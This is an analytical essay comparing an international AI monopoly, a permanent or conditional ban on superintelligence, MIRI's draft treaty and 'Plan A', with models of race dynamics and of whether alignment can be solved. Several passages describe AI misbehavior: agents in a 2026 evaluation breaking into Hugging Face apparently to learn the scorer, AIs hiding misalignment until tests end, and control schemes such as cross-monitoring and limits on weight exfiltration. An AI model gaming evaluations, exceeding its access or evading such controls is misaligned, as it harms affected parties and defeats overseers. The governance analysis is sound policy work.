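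Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this. At the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch.

An end date would not meet either government's stated objection. Trump rejects international control as such, so he would reject a ten-year version too. China objects to exclusion, and a founding seat would probably matter more to Beijing than any promised end date. The incident channel would require giving up far less sovereignty than a monopoly would, and it was still not working in mid-November. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents,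 and that the two would then have to agree on which ones were worth a call.

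## Permanent monopoly or permanent prohibition of superhuman AI

A permanent ban on superhuman AI would answer one sovereignty objection to an international monopoly, which is that a foreign-dominated laboratory would be building what every other state had renounced. Under a ban no one would build it, so China, for example, would have little reason to object to being excluded. States would still have to admit inspectors to data centers and give up a choice about their future. A ban would also permanently deny everyone the benefits of superhuman AI, even if people one day learned to make it safe.

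| | Permanent monopoly | Permanent prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build superhuman AI | One international body | Nobody |
| What inspectors must police | Everyone else's chips, training and research, and also the body's own models, staff and customers | Everyone's chips, training and research |
| What people gain | Whatever the body builds safely and shares | Safety from superhuman AI for as long as the ban holds; weaker AI stays legal |
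| How it fails | The body builds an unsafe system, loses its model weights or falls under one member's control, or an outsider builds first | Somebody breaks the ban, or it holds and people never get benefits they could have had safely |

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), by four researchers at MIRI. It calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI development well short of superintelligence, with limits that depend on how much computation a developer uses. MIRI published a short summary in May 2026.

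| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and a technical body can pause it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. Anyone with chips equal in computing power to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility. The technical body could approve exceptions, for example for medical AI.

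The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because the agreement's limits would otherwise stop working as compute needs fall, and because progress can jump without warning. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so interviews and auditors could cover many of the most important ones.

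Enforcement would start with more monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and an Executive Council would review the attack afterward. Only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, and it would decide by consensus, so the council would be unlikely to rule against either.

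The agreement has no end date. The council would hold a review conference every three years. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would not regain the right to build superintelligence. It would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving, and other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence afterward.

### Bans that are meant to end

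Scher and colleagues nonetheless intend the ban to be temporary. They think it could last for decades and that five years might be too short. Before lifting it, governments might want an alignment field with years of successes, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The last of their possible stages is the safe introduction of superintelligence.

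These conditions are in the commentary, however, not in the treaty's articles. In law the ban would continue until the council amended it, which at first would take only the consent of Washington and Beijing. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that version, an amendment failed if a single member voted against it, so one government could have kept the ban in place forever, however strong the evidence of safety. The later version makes it much easier to resume development, but at first gives countries other than the United States and China no vote on the decision.

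The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also calls for a conditional ban. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with strong public support (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The same paper cites the institute's polling, in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Nobody has said who would judge whether a consensus existed. If experts kept disagreeing, the ban would be permanent in practice, though few signatories may have wanted that.

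Advocates of a permanent prohibition are much harder to find. The closest may be Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, Aguirre would give up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability and build "tool AI" instead, hoping to get most of the same benefits. But Aguirre also co-wrote Roussel and colleagues' paper, which models a temporary halt, so his position may be less absolute than it sounds.

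Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, may have given the best reason for a permanent ban. He argues that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would be "extremely destabilizing at best and fatal at worst," in the words of *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he is right, solving alignment would not make it safe to lift the ban. He does not claim to have a good solution to this problem.

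Miotti's 2026 call to prohibit superintelligence is not necessarily a call for a permanent ban, since the preamble of his 2023 treaty allowed for building such systems once the international community was confident it could control them.

### The exempt laboratory

Advocates of a ban object that a monopoly would still allow the development of superhuman AI, which they think should worry everybody. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". A joint laboratory would probably hire the same researchers as today's companies and use much the same methods, so even without rivals it could miss the same flaws. If it made a mistake, people in every country would bear the consequences, including those in countries that had not joined.

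Supporters of a laboratory can reply that it could be allowed to build superhuman AI and still choose not to. MAGIC, for example, would go no further than it could prove safe. A careful laboratory might spend thirty years on weak systems, much as it would under a ban. This is a fair answer for a laboratory run that way, but most people who join an institution created to build advanced AI will want to build it. After twenty years without a product, its managers would also have to justify the spending to the institution's members.

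Another reply is that researchers can't solve alignment without suitable AI systems to study. Carlsmith thinks a halt should mainly give people time for research on actual AI systems, with AIs doing more and more of the work. Some of this research could continue under a ban, since existing models would stay in use. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people may be unable to recover from a failure. If they are right, a laboratory could learn about those problems only by risking such a failure. But researchers who study only weaker systems might never learn enough to justify lifting a ban. The most important disagreement between the two camps is probably whether people can learn about strong AI from weak AI, and neither has settled it.

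A laboratory would also give researchers legal jobs. A ban would put thousands of specialists out of work, and some might join a secret project. Governments had the same worry about Soviet weapons scientists, and in 1994 set up the International Science and Technology Center to employ those scientists on peaceful research. An international body banned from building superhuman AI could do something similar, though the work it offered would be less interesting.

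A monopoly's laboratory gives inspectors more to guard, because a stolen copy of its model could run on a few chips. A ban would also need a large inspection system, which Scher and colleagues concede a government could abuse. But a dictator who took control of the inspectors would still have to build a superintelligence, while one who took control of the laboratory might already have one.

Their objection, however, is to building such a laboratory now. One of their suggested conditions for lifting the ban is that governments create "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Their ban could therefore lead to the kind of monopoly it was meant to replace.

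Carlsmith gives a reason this might happen even if nobody planned it. Within one country, companies can show a neutral regulator evidence that their next system is safe without sharing their secrets with competitors. Rival powers have no regulator that both sides trust. If the United States showed its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect China to get them immediately and be able to use them in any secret project. The rivals might get around this by sharing everything, but then they would be close to running a single project. Or one coalition could impose the rules on everyone else and approve only its own work. Either arrangement would centralize power, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint.

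A permanent ban never requires anyone to approve a system, but supporters of a conditional ban need a view on who should have the exclusive right to build once the conditions are met, and for how long.

### What never building would cost

One argument against a permanent ban is that people already die from disease and aging, which superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In a line quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

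Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, so someone who cared only about expected years would accept a 97% chance of dying at once. Bostrom adds more realistic assumptions, such as that safety research makes waiting worthwhile and that years are worth less the further away they are. With these assumptions, he often recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). According to Carlsmith, even idealized slowdowns in these models are worth a few years at most, not a decade. On this view, a permanent ban is about the worst option.

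In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He explains in the forum version that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at reducing the risk to humanity's whole future, but left it out for length. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he told critics that he would not defend this narrow stance as the correct one. The paper is therefore weaker evidence against long bans than it looks.

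Critics attacked it anyway. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Other readers compared the 97% gamble to killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average number of years is the same, yet almost everyone would call that monstrous. This shows that most people care about more than the total number of years lived, including whether humanity survives. The model also depends on superintelligence being the only route to much longer lives. MIRI's ban would leave medical AI legal, and if that extended people's lives by even a few decades, many of them could wait longer for superintelligence.

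Carlsmith calls ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission. He repeats the calculation for civilization as a whole, assuming a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed that danger, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For individuals, he puts the yearly chance of death at 0.75% (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people), where Bostrom uses 2.5%. Each year of delay would then have to cut the AI risk by nearly one percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

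Carlsmith's figures also illustrate the possible harm from a permanent ban. If the chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 0.1% a year, it reaches 63% over a thousand years. People may well reduce those dangers without superhuman AI, but they would have to do so eventually. Carlsmith concludes that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that governments could enforce a ban well enough for long enough to make this an option.

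### The break-even point

Suppose that governments have to choose between a permanent monopoly and a permanent ban. Under the monopoly, three things can happen. The body may build safe superhuman AI, with probability *qₛ*, which is worth *V* more than a world without it. It may wrongly judge an unsafe system to be safe, with probability *qₑ*, which causes a loss *L*. Or it may never build, which leaves the world as it would have been under the ban. The monopoly is the better choice if

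*qₛ* × *V* > *qₑ* × *L*

If a monopoly has a 60% chance of success and a 5% chance of a fatal misjudgment, it is better than prohibition unless the loss from the misjudgment is more than 12 times the gain from success.

That ratio is hard to judge intuitively, so it helps to put every outcome on one scale. Let a future with safe superhuman AI be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds it *f*. The gain is 1 − *f* and the loss is *f*. At a ratio of 12, the ban is better only if *f* is above 12/13, which means that humanity without superhuman AI could achieve more than about 92% of what it could achieve with it. All the probabilities below are assumptions.

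| Chance of success | Chance of a fatal misjudgment | Largest acceptable loss, as a multiple of the gain | The ban is better if *f* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |

People who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about *f*. For someone who counts only years of life for people alive now, *f* is about 3% (40 years against 1,400), and the monopoly is better in every row. Someone who thinks art, love, science and self-government would mostly flourish without superhuman AI might put *f* at 99%, and would then accept a monopoly with a 60% chance of success only if the chance of a fatal misjudgment was below about 0.6%.

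Nielsen worries that someone could use an obedient superintelligence to start a war or seize power. If a third of the successes led to disaster this way, the chance of a good result would fall to 40% and the chance of a disaster would rise to 25%. The largest acceptable loss would drop from 12 times the gain to 1.6 times.

The ratio also depends on how policing would differ between a monopoly and a ban. If the laboratory raised the chance of a catastrophe caused by a thief or a rival by two percentage points, the total risk would be 7% and the ratio 8.6. If it instead stopped secret projects that would otherwise have succeeded, and cut the total risk by two points, the ratio would be 20.

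A change can also be bad even if the overall ratio of success to disaster stays high. Suppose the laboratory relaxes its safety standard, which raises its chance of success from 60% to 65% and its chance of a fatal misjudgment from 5% to 7%. The overall ratio is still above 9, but the change adds five percentage points of success for two of disaster, a ratio of 2.5. Anyone who thinks the loss is more than 2.5 times the gain should oppose it.

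A conditional ban might be better than either a permanent ban or an immediate monopoly. If *f* is 90%, the permanent ban is worth 0.90. A monopoly that starts now, with the 60% and 5% chances, is worth 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.90, or about 0.915. If governments instead ban superhuman AI for twenty years, safety research in that time cuts the chance of a fatal misjudgment to 1%, and they then set up the monopoly, the result is worth 0.951, or about 0.93 after allowing for Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe. But if the research achieved nothing, waiting would be worth slightly less than 0.90, which is worse than both alternatives. The case for a conditional ban therefore depends on whether safety research can make progress during the ban.

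### When states would gain from stopping

Governments also have to want a ban enough to keep it. Carlsmith gives an example in which a state has reason to hold back if its rival does, although critics often say that each state would do better to race whatever its rival did. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you may as well rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and even a selfish government might not want that.

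Roussel and colleagues model this formally. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are at the institute behind the Statement on Superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of escaping control if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the AI escapes control, both states lose *C*. Racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses, and *σ* represents uncertainty about the technology.

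A state does best to match its rival's pause if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

where *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The right-hand side measures the temptation to cheat. It grows with the prize for winning and with the rival's chance of getting there first. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. The table shows what the formulas imply for two evenly matched states, in the three settings that the paper plots.

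| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two thresholds, each does best to copy the other, so the result depends on trust. In the first row, a government that thought losing control was three times as bad as winning was good would keep a moratorium if it believed its rival would too, and would otherwise race.

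In an uneven race, by contrast, a leader with an 88% chance of winning in the first setting should pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4. The trailing state should match that pause only when *C* is above about 3.6. Between these values, the leader stops and the trailing state races to overtake it. This suggests that in a moratorium between the United States and China, the trailing state would be harder to persuade.

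In the model, a "pause" means careful development that one state still wins, so it describes a temporary halt. A permanent ban would be harder to maintain. A state that broke it would have no rival to beat, so with the same 15% risk it could expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If it valued a world without superhuman AI no more than a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all race, it would break the ban unless *C* was above about 5.7. If it valued that world half as much as victory, the threshold would be 2.3. A joint monopoly that shared its gains equally would be worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that left would have to beat the joint project, which gives the same threshold as a mutual pause, 1.6. On these assumptions, a shared monopoly would be easier to maintain than a permanent ban unless states valued a world without superhuman AI more than about 0.6 times as much as victory.

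These calculations leave out punishment, such as the threat of force that MIRI's agreement includes to make cheating less attractive. The model also treats each state as one player making one choice, although governments change and a moratorium would have to last through many elections. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would race regardless.

The deciding factor is therefore how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more concerned. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others then set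 up. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

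## What happens if alignment is never solved

A conditional ban and a transitional monopoly both rely on researchers eventually learning to align superhuman AI. Researchers may never manage it, and most published plans barely address what should happen then.

### Three meanings of "never solved"

Alignment may be impossible, meaning that no method could make a superhuman AI reliably pursue its developers' intended aims. It may be possible but impossible to demonstrate, so a laboratory could build an aligned system and be unable to tell it from a misaligned one that was behaving well for the moment. Or researchers may not have found a solution yet.

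The right policy depends on why alignment remains unsolved. If alignment is impossible, nobody should ever build superhuman AI, and the international body should lose its exemption from the ban on building it. If researchers cannot demonstrate that a system is aligned, they need better ways to examine AI systems more than they need better systems. If researchers only need more time, the body's members have a reason to keep funding the research.

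Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to, so people could not find the worst failures just by testing. If an ordinary system passes a million independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three times in a million, but only if the tests resemble real use. An AI that could recognize a test might pass all of them and still turn on its operators afterward.

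### Whether control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control a superintelligence. One of his arguments is a paradox. Suppose an AI must carry out every order exactly, and someone orders it to disobey. Whatever it does, it breaks the order, so no AI can follow every possible order. This argument is correct but not very worrying, because no employee could follow that order either.

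Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car is more persuasive. If a passenger tells the car to stop, it might brake in the middle of the highway, wait for a safe place, guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop, or decide that the passenger needs exercise and stop at a gym. The more the car relies on its own judgment, the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have complete safety and complete control at once. He is probably right, but alignment doesn't require both to be complete. Most passengers who needed a toilet would be happy to be taken to a rest stop. He also points out that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to build one yet, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

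Other arguments come from the theory of computation. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether it has a given property, if the property concerns the program's behavior and some programs have it while others don't. Applied to harm, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever cause harm.
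2. Take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when the original one finishes.
4. So the checker could tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. But computability results such as Rice's theorem rule out only a checker that is right about every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, for example that a program that prints the number 7 and stops will do no harm. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

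A monopoly chooses what it builds, so it could use a checker that approves a system only after finding a proof that it is safe. The checker would reject many safe systems, but it would never approve an unsafe one if the proof covered the right property.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an AI model with fixed weights and a limit on how much it can read and write, because the model always finishes. In principle, somebody could check every input. But a model that reads 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs, so a proof would have to exploit some structure in the model that nobody yet understands. Researchers would also have to define harm to people mathematically and describe the physical world accurately enough for the proof to apply to it. If the AI kept learning or designed its own successors, the proof would have to cover those later versions too.

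These difficulties are severe, and people may never overcome them for a superintelligence. But they belong to the "cannot demonstrate" case, and no theorem shows that alignment itself is impossible. Hausenloy and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that it is possible, which is that people are human-level systems and no single person has caused human extinction. This gives some reassurance about human-level AI but much less about superintelligence, because no person has ever had the power to cause extinction alone.

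### The evidence in late 2026

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes current AI systems as slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work out of. The incidents of 2026 fit that description well. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

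The agents were plainly not doing what their developers wanted, but people did find out. Kokotajlo worries about later systems that would be better at hiding what they were doing. He thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but that human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade, which he doesn't expect them to get. In the debate over Plan A, one commenter argued that AI had turned out better aligned than Kokotajlo's group had predicted, and that even systems that code about as well as the best people had done very little harm so far.

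All of this shows that alignment is unsolved, which nobody disputes, but it is very weak evidence about whether alignment can be solved, because researchers have studied models anything like today's for only a few years.

### What forty years of failure would show

Forty years of failure would be stronger evidence, though how much stronger depends on what people expected beforehand. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible or that nobody can ever demonstrate it. Suppose also that if it is solvable, researchers' chance of solving it is the same every year.

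| Yearly chance of success, if solvable | Chance of no solution within 40 years | Chance, after 40 years of failure, that no solution is possible | Chance of a solution in the first ten years | Chance of a solution in the ten years after that failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 66% | 32% | 14% |
| 2% | 56% | 36% | 15% | 12% |
| 1% | 74% | 27% | 8% | 7% |

Forty years without a solution should discourage someone who expected quick success, but someone who always thought the problem was very hard would have learned little and would see nearly as much reason to continue as at the start. Members would probably still disagree about whether to give up, so a treaty requiring them to stop "when further progress seems unlikely" would not settle the question.

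The second column also gives the chance that a monopoly lasts more than forty years if it ends only when researchers solve alignment. That chance is 30% even in the most optimistic row. If no solution is possible, the monopoly lasts forever, even if its founders sincerely called it temporary.

The officials judging the evidence would also have reasons to keep refusing approval. An official who approved an unsafe system might cause a catastrophe and would certainly get the blame, but people would not know what cures and wealth they had missed if a safe one were rejected. If alignment were possible but nobody could demonstrate that a system was aligned, an honest official would have to refuse every time, even if an aligned system were already running in the laboratory.

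### Forty years under each design

Suppose governments adopt one of these plans in 2030 and researchers still haven't solved alignment by 2070.

| Plan | What happens along the way | Position in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The laboratory stops building when it can't prove its models safe | Same monopoly, still waiting |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members must renegotiate by 2045 at the latest | Whatever they agreed, or a dispute about what applies |
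| MIRI's agreement | Thirteen review conferences | The ban continues unless the council has changed it |
| Plan A | Companies stop at about the level of the best human experts | The pause continues if the governments have kept the deal |

MAGIC has the clearest rule. If it could not prove its models safe, it would "stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs". The ban on everyone else would stay in force, so frontier AI development could halt worldwide for decades.

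It is unclear where the breakthroughs would come from in that time. Hausenloy and colleagues would let researchers outside MAGIC work on problems such as how models work internally and how to prove limits on their behavior, possibly with computing power borrowed from MAGIC. They also admit that centralizing safety research could slow it down, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a possible remedy. Without a remedy, the monopoly might be one reason alignment stayed unsolved.

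Forethought's deadline arrives whether or not anyone has solved alignment, which is its main advantage here. The members would have to decide by 2045, and they might be negotiating while an AGI they did not trust was already running in the project's data centers. They could easily sign the same terms again, and the draft guarantees them only one decision. A treaty that required a new decision every ten years would give them four by 2070.

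Scher and colleagues want MIRI's ban to last until AI development "can proceed without these risks". If alignment is never solved, the ban continues and nobody builds superintelligence. A conditional ban is then safer than a conditional monopoly, because it gives no laboratory a standing right to try to build it.

A monopoly treaty could copy this by treating who may build and whether anyone may build as separate questions. For example, if no safety case has satisfied independent reviewers after thirty years, the laboratory could lose its right to train anything beyond its current models, under a ban that applies to everyone. The monopoly would then end without opening development to companies and governments. None of the four plans has such a clause.

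### What a stuck laboratory could do

The simplest choice is to freeze at the most capable level found to be safe. Freezing earlier gives people fewer benefits, but it also gives inspectors and researchers fewer chances to make mistakes. The safe level can also change without new training. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that new techniques might make already released models much more capable, so a freeze would have to cover some research as well as training.

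A laboratory whose work on general AI was frozen could still build narrow AI, as MAGIC would at first, and any medical discoveries would make the wait easier to bear. Narrow AI would help solve alignment only indirectly, perhaps through programs that prove theorems. Somebody would also have to keep deciding when a narrow system had become general.

Another option is to make people more intelligent before they try again. In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, one reader argued that a long halt is worthwhile because it allows this, and compared making an irreversible decision before then to making one while drunk. A co-author of the scenario was skeptical, arguing that most people would accept the technology only after seeing a first generation of enhanced children grow up, so raising everyone's IQ by three standard deviations (45 points) would take at least about 40 years even if everything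 went quickly. The co-author added that many people at the leading AI companies are already very intelligent, and that this hasn't stopped them from racing.

The biology is uncertain too. A researcher who posts as kman helped write a hopeful proposal for raising adults' intelligence by editing their genes, but now calls it "very overly optimistic". Kman thinks editing embryos will quite likely work within a couple of decades. If so, a program that began in 2030 would have its first adult researchers around 2070. The option is therefore of little use to a ten-year treaty, but it might suit a permanent ban or a monopoly that expected to wait for generations.

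The riskiest option is to continue with AI systems that people contain but don't trust, an approach researchers call AI control. Plan A relies on it for AIs about as capable as the best human experts. In Alexander's description, the AIs would run in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the systems did and report anything suspicious to people, and testers would constantly try to break the defenses. If an AI still escaped, people would be ready to trade with it.

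The limit on connections is severe. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and copying them out must take twenty years, the data center can send out only about 13 kilobits, or around 400 tokens of text, a second. That might support a few researchers but not a public service. A larger model would allow proportionally more traffic, and a good way to check what leaves the building would also allow more.

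Plan A's safeguards work better with several developers than with one. A sole developer would have no AIs from other companies to guard its own models, which might share a flaw or cooperate with one another. It could have separate teams train rival models, but they would probably use similar data and methods. However, a monopoly would have only one set of data centers to secure, while Plan A would require dozens of companies to maintain the same standard for years. As Alexander says, these safeguards could not contain a superintelligence under either arrangement.

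### A long halt or a slow climb

MIRI would stop well short of expert-level AI and wait. Plan A would start with a pause of about a year, after which American and Chinese regulators would raise a shared capability ceiling at the same rate. Existing companies such as Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI would do the training in data centers that both governments could audit. In the mid-2030s everyone would stop at the level of the best human experts and have very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might plausibly solve alignment in a few years.

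In the scenario, people are confident enough by 2040 to give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected and other leaders keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterward. Alexander says this speed is only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs said they needed that long to be sure. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause at expert level could continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Plan A could therefore also become permanent, though with much more capable AI than MIRI would allow.

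Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer than necessary. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion in secret. Falling compute needs would eventually make inspections ineffective, and people would remain exposed to pandemics and nuclear war in the meantime.

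People who prefer a long halt dispute the value of continuing to build more capable AI. They tend to think that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to use. Some add that AI isn't good at the things that hold alignment research back. Plan A would also require regulators to make fine judgments about safety continuously, while a rule against training new AI is simple. One critic imagined an American regulator with 200 staff, 50 of whom had joined to protect fish from an ocean data center, trying to work out whether an Indian company had secretly made its models smarter. In this scenario, everyone else had copied the technique by the time the regulator acted.

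The AI Futures Project treats the question as open. Its scenario offers a long halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and a co-author told a reader that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Accepting that risk is much easier to defend if the alternative is a race than if a halt could last.

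### Does the halt have an exit plan?

Supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan, because it stops dangerous AI without bringing people any closer to safely resuming development. In a discussion on LessWrong, a defender of the halt replied that the agreement creates an international body that can change the rules. Once researchers produce credible safety cases, that body can judge them, and it will know far more than anyone drafting a plan today. The defender thought it would be "pretty fake" to specify anything more precise now.

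The supporter of Plan A answered that a body approving AI development would be more or less running Plan A. They still disagreed about what researchers should do in the meantime. The supporter thought MIRI's limits would greatly slow alignment research, because researchers learn most from the most capable AI they can safely study. The defender thought a government team that lacked computing power could ask the international body for more. The defender also pointed out that MIRI does want people to build superintelligence eventually, after much more care and probably after enhancing human intelligence.

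The halt has a procedure for ending, and Plan A's exit is no more definite, since it also depends on officials accepting a safety case. But a procedure is useless if nobody ever produces a safety case worth judging. The charge that the halt has no exit is therefore strongest if alignment is solvable but requires experiments on capable AI. If alignment is impossible, Plan A has no exit either, and it would leave people waiting with expert-level AIs that they had never learned to trust. If alignment is possible but nobody can demonstrate it, Plan A might be the more dangerous of the two, because governments with a target date and a workforce of persuasive AIs might accept a safety case that was wrong.

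A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize the scenario advised removing every date after the deal, because the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in alignment. He also thought the scenario moved far too abruptly from beginning to trust AIs in 2039 to handing over power in 2040, since ordinary people could not understand such a change in time to consent to it.

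### How long a halt can last

The case against a long halt depends heavily on the claim that it would break down. A supporter of Plan A said in the LessWrong discussion that such regimes often broke down in wargames his group had run, though governments could make them harder to leave. He did not describe how they broke down. In another exercise, players who had a cautious and competent American government pause AI development won easily. When the cautious and competent government was China's instead, the AIs won easily, and the player who reported this thought China had much less leverage. These games are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan, but they provide little evidence about how often real agreements fail, because the results depend on what the players assume.

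One of Plan A's authors estimates, with wide error bars, a 35% to 40% chance that an international deal to slow or pause AI would dissolve or become much less effective within five years, with the risk split about evenly between the two. If that rate continued, the deal would have only a 2% to 3% chance of surviving forty years in good condition, and about a 17% to 21% chance of surviving at all. These figures are likely too low, because the rate would probably fall once a deal had lasted a decade and governments had got used to it. Still, anyone who thinks alignment may take forty years has to explain how a deal or a monopoly would last that long.

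Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A would make a collapse more dangerous, because companies would keep adding chips while AI software stopped improving. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and around 14 hours in 2040.

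Plan A would deter cheating by letting each country destroy the other's machines. American data centers would stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the rival. Forethought doubts that this threat would be credible. A government might need days to detect cheating, which could be too long. It would then have to give up its own data centers too, and both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of their physical economies. China would end up worse off, with its computing power falling from about half that of the United States to a tenth, because both countries would fall back on chips they had stored before the deal.

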